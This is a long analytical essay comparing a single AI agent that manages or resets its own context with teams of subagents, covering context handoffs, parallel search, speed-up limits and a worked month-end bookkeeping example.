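The ledger task was much harder at 40,000 tokens than the arithmetic was at 63,000, probably because its later steps needed information scattered through the earlier ones. The two tests ran on different systems, so the comparison is loose. The model's own earlier mistakes may also have caused some of the decline on the ledger task. Anchan and Sen cite Sinha and colleagues, who found that errors already in the context make further errors more likely.

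The right fix therefore depends on the problem. An agent that forgets an instruction can keep a copy of it near the end of its context, without a reset. An agent that has to connect many earlier details may need to remove the ones it no longer needs. A fresh start can help most when the context contains the agent's own mistakes, provided the summary omits them.

### Resetting without a second agent

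The fresh conversations in the ledger experiment ran one after another on the same model, with a note passed between them. An agent can do the same by resetting its own context. In Anchan and Sen's model of tasks with several branches, one agent that clears its context between branches gets the same benefit as using a separate agent for each one, and they call the second agent "incidental".

An agent that doesn't delegate therefore keeps all of this gain under the lenient definition. Under the strict definition, it would do worse on long tasks and could not finish a task too long for its context window.

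Many developers use subagents mainly to preserve context, and Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists this use first. For example, a subagent can read forty files and return the one fact that the main agent needs. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* notes that clearing the main conversation gives a similarly clean start but loses the history. A single agent can get the same clean context without losing the history if its software lets it save the history, read the files in an empty context, and then reload the history with the answer added. Its main task has to wait while it reads the files.

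There are several ways to do this, and they lose different things.

The most common way for an agent to keep working past its context limit is to continue from a summary, which developers call compaction. OpenAI warns that a summary can leave out why a fix failed or how part of a program behaves. An agent that doesn't know why a fix failed may well try it again. Each new summary also compresses the one before it, so a detail remains available only if every summary includes it.

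OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an experimental alternative in which the agent keeps notes that persist from one context to the next and can search its earlier contexts. If the notes omit a test result, the agent can go back and find it, but it may still miss a detail that it has no reason to look for.

An agent can also replace each piece of work with its result once it finishes, as in a study by Sun and colleagues that Anchan and Sen cite. For example, if the agent spends thirty steps finding out which version of a library a program uses, it can replace those steps with the version number and leave the rest of its context untouched. Anything else it noticed during those steps is lost, as with a subagent's report.

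Handoffs lose nothing if the agent can write down the complete state of the task. A chess position, a table of contracts already checked, and a program with all its tests come close to this ideal. The state of a negotiation is much harder to write down in full, because a list of agreed terms doesn't show which concessions the other side made reluctantly.

Longer notes lose less information but take up space in every later step. Anchan and Sen show that the best length is the point where the benefit of one more token of notes equals the burden of carrying it through later steps. They measured a lower handoff tax for notes that averaged 255 tokens than for notes that averaged 137, which suggests that very short summaries lose more than they save.

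Context management had an unusually large effect when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9%, for less money, with OpenAI's own software, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Together these changes raised a single agent's score by 37 percentage points, but the test does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Millions of tokens is several times its context window, so the model must be working across context resets.

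Resetting the context can also help an agent check its own work. Anthropic recommends having a subagent review code because the subagent doesn't share the main agent's assumptions. A single agent can get some of the same benefit by saving its history and reading the finished code in an empty context. Anchan and Sen find it plausible that a check from a fresh context catches more errors than one made mid-task, but they did not test this. The reviewer would still be the same model with the same blind spots.

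### Loading instructions only when needed

Instructions take up context too. A customer service agent might need rules for refunds, deliveries, invoices and complaints, along with the tools for each. Companies have often given each subject its own subagent. A single agent can instead have each set of rules as a skill, a file of instructions that it loads only when a task needs it. Until then, its context contains only a short description of each skill.

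Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises many companies to fold their subagents back into the main agent in this way. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, one agent with skills often did better work than a set of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and was often faster and cheaper. One customer found the single agent about twice as fast as its team of agents. Another had struggled to make a dozen specialist subagents sound like the same company.

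Anthropic still recommends subagents in three situations: when a full context measurably harms one agent's performance, when several tasks need to run in parallel in disposable contexts, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. An agent that doesn't delegate can remedy the first by resetting its context, and its designers can remedy the third by tidying up its instructions and letting it load tools as needed. It has no substitute for running tasks in parallel.

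KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) explains that Anthropic advises companies that split the work to divide it by context, not by subject. A part of a program with a clean interface is a good place to divide, whereas separate billing and delivery specialists will keep needing each other's information. By the same principle, a single agent should reset after finishing a component, for example, and not halfway through a change that affects three components.

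Merging subagents into one agent can also cause new mistakes. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer support agent became faster but began answering a question about delivery dates without looking up the date, as the shipping specialist had done. Anthropic also found that agents choose tools less accurately once their prompt describes more than 30 to 50 of them. Its evidence is mostly anecdotal, since it doesn't name the customers, and KIberblick points out that the article also promotes Anthropic's migration tools. The advice is still notable because Anthropic charges by the token and would earn more from large teams of agents.

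*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) gives conditions under which one agent can replace a team. The team's exchanges must be able to run in sequence, its members must share one history with no private information, and all of them must use the same model. A pipeline meets these conditions, as does a writer who revises after a critic's comments. Debates and teams that take many independent samples do not.

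Li tested three such replacements with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. On average, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school maths and rose from 84% to 88% on multi-hop questions. Both systems scored 100% on programming, but Li checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked.

An agent can relax one of these conditions by clearing its context between attempts at a problem. Li's single agent keeps everything in one history, so its second attempt can copy the first. With a cleared context, an agent can make independent attempts one after the other. This takes longer than using a team, and the agent can still draw on a different model's strengths only through brief tool calls.

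Having too many skills can make it harder for an agent to choose the right one. Li varied the number of skills from 5 to 200 and found that the model chose reliably up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy dropped sharply. Similarity between skills reduced accuracy more than their number did. Sorting the skills into categories helped, because the model could choose a category first and then a skill within it. The threshold will differ for newer models, but a company with two hundred overlapping procedures should probably merge some of them before giving them to any agent.

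### The strongest cases for splitting the work

Of the results Anchan and Sen discuss, two seem to favour teams most strongly. In the first, Meyerson and colleagues completed a million-step task without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

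Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to new model calls that saw only the information needed for that move. Several calls voted on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes. The system then passed the exact position of every disk to the next step. Even one error per million steps would leave only a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. Passing on the complete position means almost no information is lost between steps, and voting reduces the errors within each step.

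One agent with resets could use the same method under the lenient definition. It would clear its context after every move, carry the position forward and sample its own answer several times. A team has to make the moves in order as well, so it would gain little speed except by collecting votes in parallel. The agent would have to go through the moves in its own loop, however, and not leave them to a script that chains a million model calls. (For this particular puzzle, it could write a few lines of ordinary code that solve it without calling a model at all.)

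The second result is closer to office work. Jwalapuram and colleagues tested models on a task with several investors, whose transactions were listed among long tables of prices. Each investor's transactions depended on one another but not on those of other investors. An expert designed a team in which one agent extracted the data for each investor and another did the calculations, with ordinary software controlling the order. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it took the most common of several answers and 96.5 with the team. The total cost rose only from $478 to $555.

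A single agent could probably achieve most of that gain by taking one investor at a time, extracting the relevant rows, saving them, resetting its context and doing the calculations. As Anchan and Sen describe it, the expert's design does not require two contexts to be active at once. But the comparison did not include an agent that worked this way, so this is an inference.

Finding the right places to split the task is harder. Six automated systems for building teams had the same opportunity to find them and gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. A single agent that chooses when to reset its own context might do just as badly. The simplest solution is for the expert to write the procedure as a skill. A newer model might also find the split itself, since each investor's transactions form an obvious unit.

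Splitting a task gives a model the best conditions for each step by starting it in a fresh context, but the model still has to be able to do the step. GPT-4o scored 22.1 alone and 22.6 with the expert's design, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the ledger experiment, rose only from 26.1 to 36.1.

### Material that must stay together

Suppose a company asks an agent which of its 3,000 supplier contracts would end if the company changed owners. At 10,000 tokens each, the contracts would fill the agent's context window more than thirty times. But the agent can record the relevant clause and page number from each contract in a table and drop the rest from its context. The verdict by this check is *keep*, although a team could read the contracts sooner.

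Suppose investigators have 4.5 million tokens of witness statements and want to find every contradiction between them. The agent can't reduce each statement to a row in a table, because it doesn't know in advance which details will matter. The colour of a car, for example, may matter only because another witness gives a different colour ten volumes later.

The agent could compare the statements directly. If it can read 900,000 tokens at once, it can split the material into ten pieces and read every pair together. That takes 45 contexts and about 40 million tokens, which would cost about $650 in uncached input at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Some contradictions appear only when three statements are read together. To cover every combination of three, the agent would need to split the material into fifteen smaller pieces and read 455 contexts, which would cost about $6,600. The cost soon becomes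 prohibitive if a contradiction depends on more than three statements.

Delegating to subagents would not remove this limit. If the subagents run on the same model as the main agent, their context windows are no larger, so a team can work through the 455 combinations faster but still can't fit all the statements in one window. Neither system can do a task that requires all 4.5 million tokens at once, so a buyer has no reason to prefer the team for it.

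Few tasks are that demanding, because an agent can usually narrow the search. It could list the people, times and places in each statement, look for conflicts in the list, and reread the original passages that seem to disagree. Human investigators do much the same with an index and a timeline. Like them, the agent would miss contradictions that involve details it hadn't listed.

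## Tasks that need a broad search in parallel

An agent that spends two minutes on each of 3,000 supplier contracts needs about four days to read them all. Twenty agents could finish in five hours. The difference hardly matters to an owner who plans to sell the company next year. But if a bidder wants an answer in 16 hours, a single agent can read only about a sixth of the contracts in time.

The fourth check is parallel breadth. Delegating gives a large advantage only if a task has many independent places to look and the answer loses value while one agent works through them. Extra agents can't speed up an urgent legal brief much, because it is mostly one connected argument. Several agents could search an archive of old newspapers in parallel, but a historian can often wait a week for the results.

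### How much time a team can save

Engineers who build computers with several processors use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out the most time that parallel work can save. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in order, *n* agents can finish at most this many times faster than one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 95% of a task can run in parallel, a team of 20 agents finishes it about ten times faster than a single agent. The sequential 5% takes as long as before and the other 95% takes a twentieth of the time, for a total of 0.05 + 0.0475 = 0.0975 of the original time. Adding agents can never make the team more than 20 times faster, because the sequential 5% takes the same time however many there are.

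| Share that can run in parallel | 4 agents | 20 agents | 950 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times faster | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| 99.9% | 4.0 | 19.6 | 487 |

Real teams of agents fall short of these limits. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in a September interview that on some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost (translated into Chinese in 林, 2026, *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*). He said sixteen agents follow a similar pattern, with slightly lower efficiency. Amdahl's law can't explain the extra cost, because an agent that is waiting for a sequential step writes no tokens. The four agents must have spent part of their time repeating each other's work or keeping each other informed.

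The gain also depends heavily on the task. Brown considers web search extremely easy to run in parallel and mathematics fairly easy, but he doubts that 10,000 agents would help much with a novel. When Vals AI had agents build applications, teams ranged from about a quarter faster than one agent to more than twice as slow.

Searching a database is close to the ideal case for parallel search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes how Claude agents searched DNA data for unfamiliar families of proteins. They found an enzyme system next to a series of DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind much of modern gene editing. About 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences, according to *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026).

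The search lasted 21 hours. If all 950 agents worked throughout, that comes to 19,950 agent-hours, or about six minutes per sequence. One agent working at the same pace would have taken 2.3 years. This estimate is probably too high, since some agents may have been idle or duplicated others' work, but even a quarter of it would be about seven months.

A slow search could have found the same enzymes, since the DNA would not have changed. But a rival laboratory might have published first, and Anthropic's biologists couldn't have started their experiments until the search found something. A group in no hurry could also have waited a year for a faster model.

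### When breadth changes the answer

If the items are independent and don't change, one agent can work through them all and give the same answer as a team, only later. The answer gets worse if the agent runs out of time or the items change while it works. For example, an agent that takes three minutes to assess each of 300 rental flats needs 15 hours, and by then someone else may have taken the best one.

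How much it matters that a search is left half-finished depends on what the principal wants from it. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a task as a network of steps, in which each step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. It scores one agent and a team of four on coverage, the share of steps finished, which is what matters to someone checking every supplier for sanctions. It also scores them on the best result among the finished steps, which is what matters to someone looking for a good hotel.

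The best result usually improves much more slowly than coverage. Suppose the agent rates each hotel from 0 to 100 and every score is equally likely. The best of *n* hotels then scores 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 91 for ten hotels and 95 for twenty. If a single agent can rate ten hotels by the deadline and a team can rate twenty, the team's choice is only about four points better on average.

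That arithmetic assumes good options are common. If only one of 200,000 sequences is worth finding, an agent that searches half of them has a 50% chance of finding it, and a team that searches all of them is twice as likely to succeed. So a broad search helps most when good options are rare and time is limited.

Breadth can also mean attempting the same problem several times. Anchan and Sen work out when this beats letting one agent think for longer with the same total number of tokens. Let *ε* be the chance that a single attempt fails. In their worked example, the attempts all succeed or fail together with probability *ρ*, perhaps because they rely on the same false belief, and are otherwise independent. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is then

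*ρε* + (1 − *ρ*)*ε*<sup>N</sup>

Making more attempts shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves *ρε*, the error from shared failures. A single agent has an error of at least *ε*<sub>∞</sub>, however long it thinks. With enough attempts, repeated sampling has a lower error than one agent thinking longer if *ρε* is less than *ε*<sub>∞</sub>.

Suppose one attempt fails 30% of the time and *ρ* is 0.2, so shared failures come to 6%. Three attempts all fail 8.2% of the time, which is better than longer thinking can do if its error rate never drops below 10%. But if longer thinking can reach 2%, no number of attempts will match it, because the shared failures remain.

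This formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the user needs a way to identify the right answer. A test suite can do this for a program and a proof checker for a theorem, but nothing comparable exists for a sales forecast. Anchan and Sen also did not measure *ρ* for any model. They cite Yang and colleagues, who found that adding more agents of the same kind soon stops helping, while mixed groups keep improving as they grow.

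An agent that doesn't delegate can also make independent attempts, though it has to make them one after another if they involve actions. Eight such attempts take eight times as long but are no less accurate than eight by separate copies of the same model.

### What tests of broad search have found

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), which describes a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents to pursue different parts of it. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the team outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the right answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent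 searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic wrote that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent in 2025 could not easily have used as many tokens as a team, because its context would have filled up. Current agents can work for much longer by resetting their context.

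Many of the questions people asked didn't need a team of agents. Anthropic told the lead agent that finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, that a direct comparison might need two to four subagents, and that complex research might need more than ten. Without such rules, early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. They also duplicated work. For example, when the lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, two subagents investigated the same current supply chains while another studied the car industry's chip shortage in 2021.

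In *SearchSwarm*, a more recent paper, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to divide research questions among parallel subagents. Each subagent starts with an empty context and a brief on what the main agent already knows, what remains uncertain and why the subtask matters. The subagent returns a short report with a source for every important conclusion. The trained model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, compared with 43.4 for the model it was built from, which had no way to manage its context.

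Most of the 24.7-point gain may come from better use of context rather than from parallel search. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size, scored 67.9. Lan and colleagues list its makers among those who manage context in simpler ways, such as keeping only part of the tool outputs. The two models were trained differently, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a small model can do about as well on this benchmark without subagents.

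SearchSwarm delegates under both definitions used here, although Lan and colleagues describe it as single-agent context management because its subagents are the same model in fresh contexts. An agent that reset its own context for each subtask should do about as well without delegating, but it would take longer.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains Kimi's Agent Swarm differently, using reinforcement learning to teach the main agent to distribute tasks while keeping the subagents' parameters fixed. Lan and colleagues list Kimi K2.5 at 78.4 on BrowseComp with context management, ten points above SearchSwarm. But K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and SearchSwarm has 30 billion, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of either swarm.

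BrowseComp is also an imperfect test of breadth, because a question may need a long search but has one short answer. WideSearch, in which agents fill in large tables of facts, is closer to the board-member example. A fair test would have a single agent and a team each fill in the same large table, and would record the accuracy, cost and time of each. Lan and colleagues did not use WideSearch, and none of their comparisons includes a current frontier model.

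### A search for software bugs

Finding security flaws in software requires a broad search, and it is urgent because an attacker may find the flaws first. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compared two ways of using many agents for this. In the coordinated version, 45 agents received the same instructions to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and real. In the uncoordinated version, agents worked alone on sections of code that the researchers had assigned.

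Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The uncoordinated agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw. However, the uncoordinated agents had instructions to search only each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws that the coordinated agents found were outside those directories. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic considers the two groups' token use per flaw comparable.

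So coordination mainly let the agents choose where to look, and did not clearly make them better at searching the same code. They also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

Neither version was a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well one would do. A single agent can also choose where to look and build tools, but it can't work in 45 places at once. If it wrote 40 tokens per second without a break, it would need about eight days to write 27 million tokens. That might be fast enough for a routine yearly review, but it would be too slow for a company that has just learned attackers are inside its systems.

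The coordinated agents kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and they found only 12 of the 21 that the uncoordinated agents found. This suggests that many more remained even after 27 million tokens. A single agent that stopped after one day would probably miss most of the flaws a team could find in the same time. For an urgent search like this one, the verdict is at best *keep at a cost*.

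### What one agent can do instead

An agent that doesn't delegate has several ways to search broadly. The simplest is to make many tool calls at once. Suppose an agent has to read 100 web pages, each of which takes ten seconds to load and five seconds to read. Reading them one at a time takes 25 minutes. If the agent requests 20 pages at a time, it waits ten seconds for each batch to load, and the job takes about nine minutes.

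Amdahl's law limits the speedup here too, because waiting, which makes up two-thirds of the work, can run in parallel, but reading has to happen in one loop. Even if the agent requested all 100 pages at once, it would need more than eight minutes to read them. Large batches also fill its context quickly, since 20 pages of 5,000 tokens each take up 100,000 tokens.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. That figure reflects the combined effect of the lead agent starting three to five subagents at once and each subagent using three or more tools at once. An agent that doesn't delegate could only adopt the parallel tool use.

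Writing an ordinary program can save much more time, because the agent doesn't have to read every item. To find the board members of S&P 500 technology companies, an agent could write a script that downloads each company's annual filing and extracts the list of directors. The agent would then check the results and look up the few companies where the script failed. Even if the script ran on a thousand machines at once, it would still count as the agent's own work.

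Programs can also be more reliable than agents at repetitive retrieval. Anthropic describes a test in which a research team asked several AI agents to collect sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database of viral genes. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a dataset. When the team gave the agents a conventional retrieval program, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. More agents making the same kinds of mistakes would probably have helped much less.

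An agent can also rank the items with a quick method and study only the most promising. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents in the DNA search identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. If a program could have picked out the same 3,500 candidates, one agent could have spent six minutes on each and finished in about 15 days instead of 2.3 years.

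But whoever wrote the program would have needed to know what to look for. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an agent spotted the unusual repeats by eye. Programs for finding repeats in DNA have existed for decades, so it would be easy to scan the database for this pattern now. The hard part was noticing that it might be important. A single agent could examine a random sample by eye, notice something odd and write a program to search the whole database for it. This works if the pattern is common enough to appear in the sample. If it occurs once in 200,000 sequences, the agent will almost certainly miss it.

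These methods fail when every item needs judgement. A program can find the word "ownership" in 3,000 contracts, but it can't reliably decide whether an unusual clause would let a supplier leave after a merger.

The lenient definition partly solves this problem, because it lets an agent call a model with one bounded question. The agent could make a separate call for each contract, all at the same time. Each call would ask whether a change of ownership would end the agreement, and the agent would collect all the answers before doing anything else. This would take minutes, and the agent could then read the doubtful contracts itself. A designer who worries about having many decision-makers might still object to 3,000 such calls, and the strict definition rules them out.

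No such method helps if each item needs a series of actions that depend on one another. To confirm a security flaw, an agent has to follow data through several files, run the program, see what happens and try again. Live conversations are harder still. If a hospital urgently needs a part and wants an agent to phone 50 suppliers within the next 20 minutes, a single loop can make only a few of those calls, one after another, so the verdict for the phone calls is *give up*. The agent could email all 50 in one batch of tool calls, but the replies might come too late.

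### Do more agents solve harder problems?

All of this assumes that a team's main advantage in a broad search is speed. Some recent results suggest that very large teams might also solve problems that a single agent never could.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Patel (2026) says in *Noam Brown* that 10,000 agents used 130 billion tokens on it in 88 hours. He compares this to one person thinking full time for 4,000 years, and is surprised that so many agents could work together without losing more efficiency.

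Brown argues for large teams of agents because models do better the longer they think. At some point, the principal can no longer wait for the answer, and adding agents allows more thinking in the same time. He accepts that this is less efficient than one long line of thought, because no single agent has all the context. He credits the solution mostly to the underlying model and, according to 林, less than 10% to the use of many agents.

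OpenAI did not run the task with a single agent, so we don't know how long one would have taken. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout and wasted nothing, one agent at the same pace would have needed 880,000 hours, or about a century. If speed only doubled each time the number of agents quadrupled, as in Brown's smaller tests, 10,000 agents would be 100 times faster than one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. The second estimate is a long extrapolation, because OpenAI's published measurements stop at about 16 agents.

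The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster. But he argues that they add much less to a system's ability to solve harder problems, and that the gains in ability shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide them.

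Naam also points out that results do not grow in proportion to activity. At OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This is weak evidence about teams, since a shortage of computing power could hold back experiments however many agents were available. Brown likewise mentions that experiments take time, that some have to wait for the results of others, and that all need chips. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the picture may change.

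Brown and Naam both think that extra agents mainly add speed, and Brown credits the model itself with most of the ability. They differ more on what speed can achieve. Brown's account implies that longer thinking keeps improving the answer. If so, a team that does a century of work in four days can in practice do things that a single agent can't. Naam's argument suggests that extra thinking soon stops helping on the hardest problems, in which case a team will get stuck at about the same point as a single agent given enough time.

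For an agent that doesn't delegate, the dispute matters mainly for the largest problems. Few buyers want to use 130 billion tokens on one question, and those who do will prefer a team under either view, because even Brown's smaller speed-up would save them about a year. On smaller problems, a better model helps a single agent as well as a team, and can cut a search from a week to a day.

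## Sorting one job task by task: a worked example

People who hire a bookkeeper usually want a whole job done, and one job can mix tasks that pass all four checks with tasks that don't. Suppose a small kitchenware wholesaler wants an agent to do as much of its month-end accounts as it can without delegating. The company and its numbers are fictional.

### Deciding what counts as finished

Sorting starts with the finished result, because a small change in it can change a verdict. A draft tax return needs no signature, for example, but a filed one does. This owner wants five things by the next morning: books that agree with the bank, a stock figure based on a real count, supplier payments on their way, a report explaining the month's profit, and a filed tax return. The month is the last of the financial year, so the full count and the return both fall due. (In practice the return would often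 follow weeks later.)

The next step is to split the job into tasks. An official US list, O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, includes reconciling bank transactions, matching orders with invoices, maintaining inventory records, working out costs from price lists, compiling reports and submitting tax forms. In small businesses, bookkeepers may also make purchases and keep track of overdue accounts, according to Athens Technical College's *Accounting* (2021). The wholesaler's job therefore includes comparing suppliers' prices and reminding customers to pay.

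It helps to split a task when its parts would get different results on the same check. The Australian Taxation Office describes a stocktake as physically counting the stock and valuing each item. Only the counting needs a body, so counting and valuing are separate tasks here.

### The two yes-or-no checks

Counting the stock fails the check for physical presence. The agent can print the count sheets, and it should leave the expected quantities off them so that staff record what is on the shelf, but this saves only a few minutes of an eight-hour task. After staff finish the count, the agent can value the stock at cost using the purchase price, freight, insurance and customs duty from the company's invoices.

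Two tasks fail the check for authority because the company's payments need dual approval and its tax return needs a signature. Under the IRS's *Signing of returns, statements, and other documents made by corporations*, a US corporation's president, treasurer or another authorised officer must sign its income tax return. An owner who signs whatever the agent produces is taking a risk. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, notes that the British authorities can already prosecute people who knowingly or recklessly make untrue statements about indirect taxes, without having to prove dishonesty.

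### Context and breadth

Three hundred bank transactions, at about 100 tokens each, take up 30,000 tokens, which fits easily in an agent's context. The desk tasks are also closely connected. A bank payment settles an invoice, the invoice sets the cost of some stock, and the cost of stock affects the profit in the report. These connections favour using one agent that has seen all the records. If the agent resets its context between tasks, the ledger still holds most of what it needs.

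Mistakes also stay in the ledger. AccountingBench, a 2025 test, had models close a real software company's books month after month. The strongest models were typically within 1% of a human accountant's balances after the first month but did worse over time, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*.

Only the price comparison gains much from parallel work. For each of 200 suppliers, the agent has to log in, find the right products, convert the pack sizes and add delivery charges. Each action depends on the one before, so a single bounded call to another model can't replace them. At a minute per supplier, one agent needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, while twenty subagents could finish in ten minutes.

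### Cost and time compared with a team

The last step is to ask whether a team of agents would do the remaining tasks better. Some companies split this work finely. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for a financial close, including agents for accruals (costs that belong to the month but have no invoice yet), fixed assets, and deliveries that don't match their invoices.

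*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests fairly directly whether subagents help. Experts wrote 160 month-end tasks for fictional companies, each with a checklist for grading the answer. Eight models did the tasks both in a single loop and with software, modelled on the finance company Ramp's, that let them start subagents.

The Ramp version scored 1.2 percentage points higher on average, but only 0.3 points higher when one model, Grok 4.5, is excluded. Grok gained 7.5 points, but the subagents may not have caused that gain, because the Ramp software also blocked repeated tool calls and checked each call for errors. Claude Fable 5, the best model, started almost five subagents per task and scored 0.8 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

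For ordinary accounting tasks, the wholesaler has little reason to prefer a team, so the verdict is *keep*, but the owner still needs to check the work. Working alone, Fable 5 met 59% of the checklist items on reconciliation and data entry, 57% on explaining variances and 51% on accruals and similar schedules. Only 9.5% of its runs were completely right. The wholesaler's routine work should go better than that, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose the hardest companies from a larger pool and stronger models have come out since.

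The choice of model affects the price more than the choice between one agent and a team. With a limit of $50 per task, Fable 5 spent $32 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 spent $5, and their scores were within four points of each other. A bookkeeper paid the median US wage of $24.36 an hour (O*NET OnLine) would cost $146 for a six-hour reconciliation, much more than either model.

### The verdicts

These results use the lenient definition and assume the accounts are due the next morning. All the times are invented, but the agent's times for the ordinary desk tasks are close to those of the faster models that Benchek and colleagues tested.

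| Task | Human hours | Agent minutes | Deciding factor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile 300 bank transactions | 6 | 15 | Fits in context | Keep |
| Match and record supplier invoices | 5 | 20 | Fits in context | Keep |
| Calculate accruals and depreciation | 4 | 15 | Fits in context | Keep |
| Count the stock | 8 | – | Physical presence | Give up |
| Value the stock | 3 | 10 | Fits in context | Keep |
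| Compare prices from 200 suppliers | 10 | 200 | Parallel breadth | Keep at a cost |
| Prepare and approve supplier payments | 3 | 10 | Authority | Prepare and hand back |
| Remind customers of overdue invoices | 2 | 5 | Access granted in advance | Keep |
| Write the management report | 5 | 15 | Needs the other results together | Keep |
| Prepare, sign and file the tax return | 4 | 20 | Authority | Prepare and hand back |

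The job takes a person 50 hours. The agent keeps 25 hours of the work (50%), keeps another 10 with drawbacks (20%), prepares and hands back 7 (14%), and gives up 8 (16%). People still need half an hour to approve the payments and half an hour to sign the return. With the 8 hours the agent gives up, they have 9 hours of work, nearly all of it spent counting.

### A stricter definition and a shorter deadline

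Under the strict definition, the agent can't reset its context, so the whole job has to fit in one context window. The price comparison doesn't fit, so its verdict changes to *give up*. If each supplier's pages take up 8,000 tokens, 200 suppliers need 1.6 million, and leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can hold only about a million.

Suppose the other tasks together fill 600,000 tokens. The agent writes the management report near the end, when it has to reread most of that text at every action, so the report moves to *keep at a cost*. Under the strict definition, the agent also can't rely on account codes suggested by a model inside the accounting software, but it can code 300 transactions itself.

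The owner could reverse both changes by assigning the report separately and splitting the suppliers into two batches. The owner, rather than the agent, would then decide on each fresh start.

The effect of a one-hour deadline depends on whether it applies to each task or to the whole job. If each task has its own hour, only the price comparison fails. A slow model could also fail other tasks (Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 81 minutes per task in the accounting test), but a buyer can fix that by choosing a faster model.

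If the whole job is due one hour after the stock count arrives, the agent would need all 60 minutes to record the invoices, reconcile the bank, calculate the accruals and value the stock, and would finish the report 15 minutes late. A team could do many of the tasks at the same time and draft everything in 55 minutes, provided it lost no more than five minutes to coordination.

| Conditions | Keep | Keep at a cost | Prepare and hand back | Give up |
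|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, due next morning | 50% | 20% | 14% | 16% |
| Strict, due next morning | 40% | 10% | 14% | 36% |
| Lenient, one hour per task | 50% | 0% | 14% | 36% |
| Lenient, one hour for the whole job | 36% | 0% | 0% | 64% |

Even the 36% in the last row is generous, because an owner who needed the report within the hour would have no use for four finished tasks without it.

### Why hours overstate value

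The same problem affects the first row. Suppose the owner values the accounts and report at $1,200, the filed tax return at $400, the price comparison at $250, the supplier payments at $100 and the customer reminders at $50, for a total of $2,000. Without a stock count, nobody knows the profit, so the accounts and the tax return are worth nothing. The payments also don't go out without approval.

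If nobody does the steps the agent can't do, only the price comparison and the reminders keep their value. The agent does 70% of the work by hours, including tasks it keeps at some disadvantage, but delivers $300 of the $2,000, or 15% of the value. The other 85% depends on the nine hours of work left undone. If only the signature is missing, the loss is $400, although signing takes half an hour.

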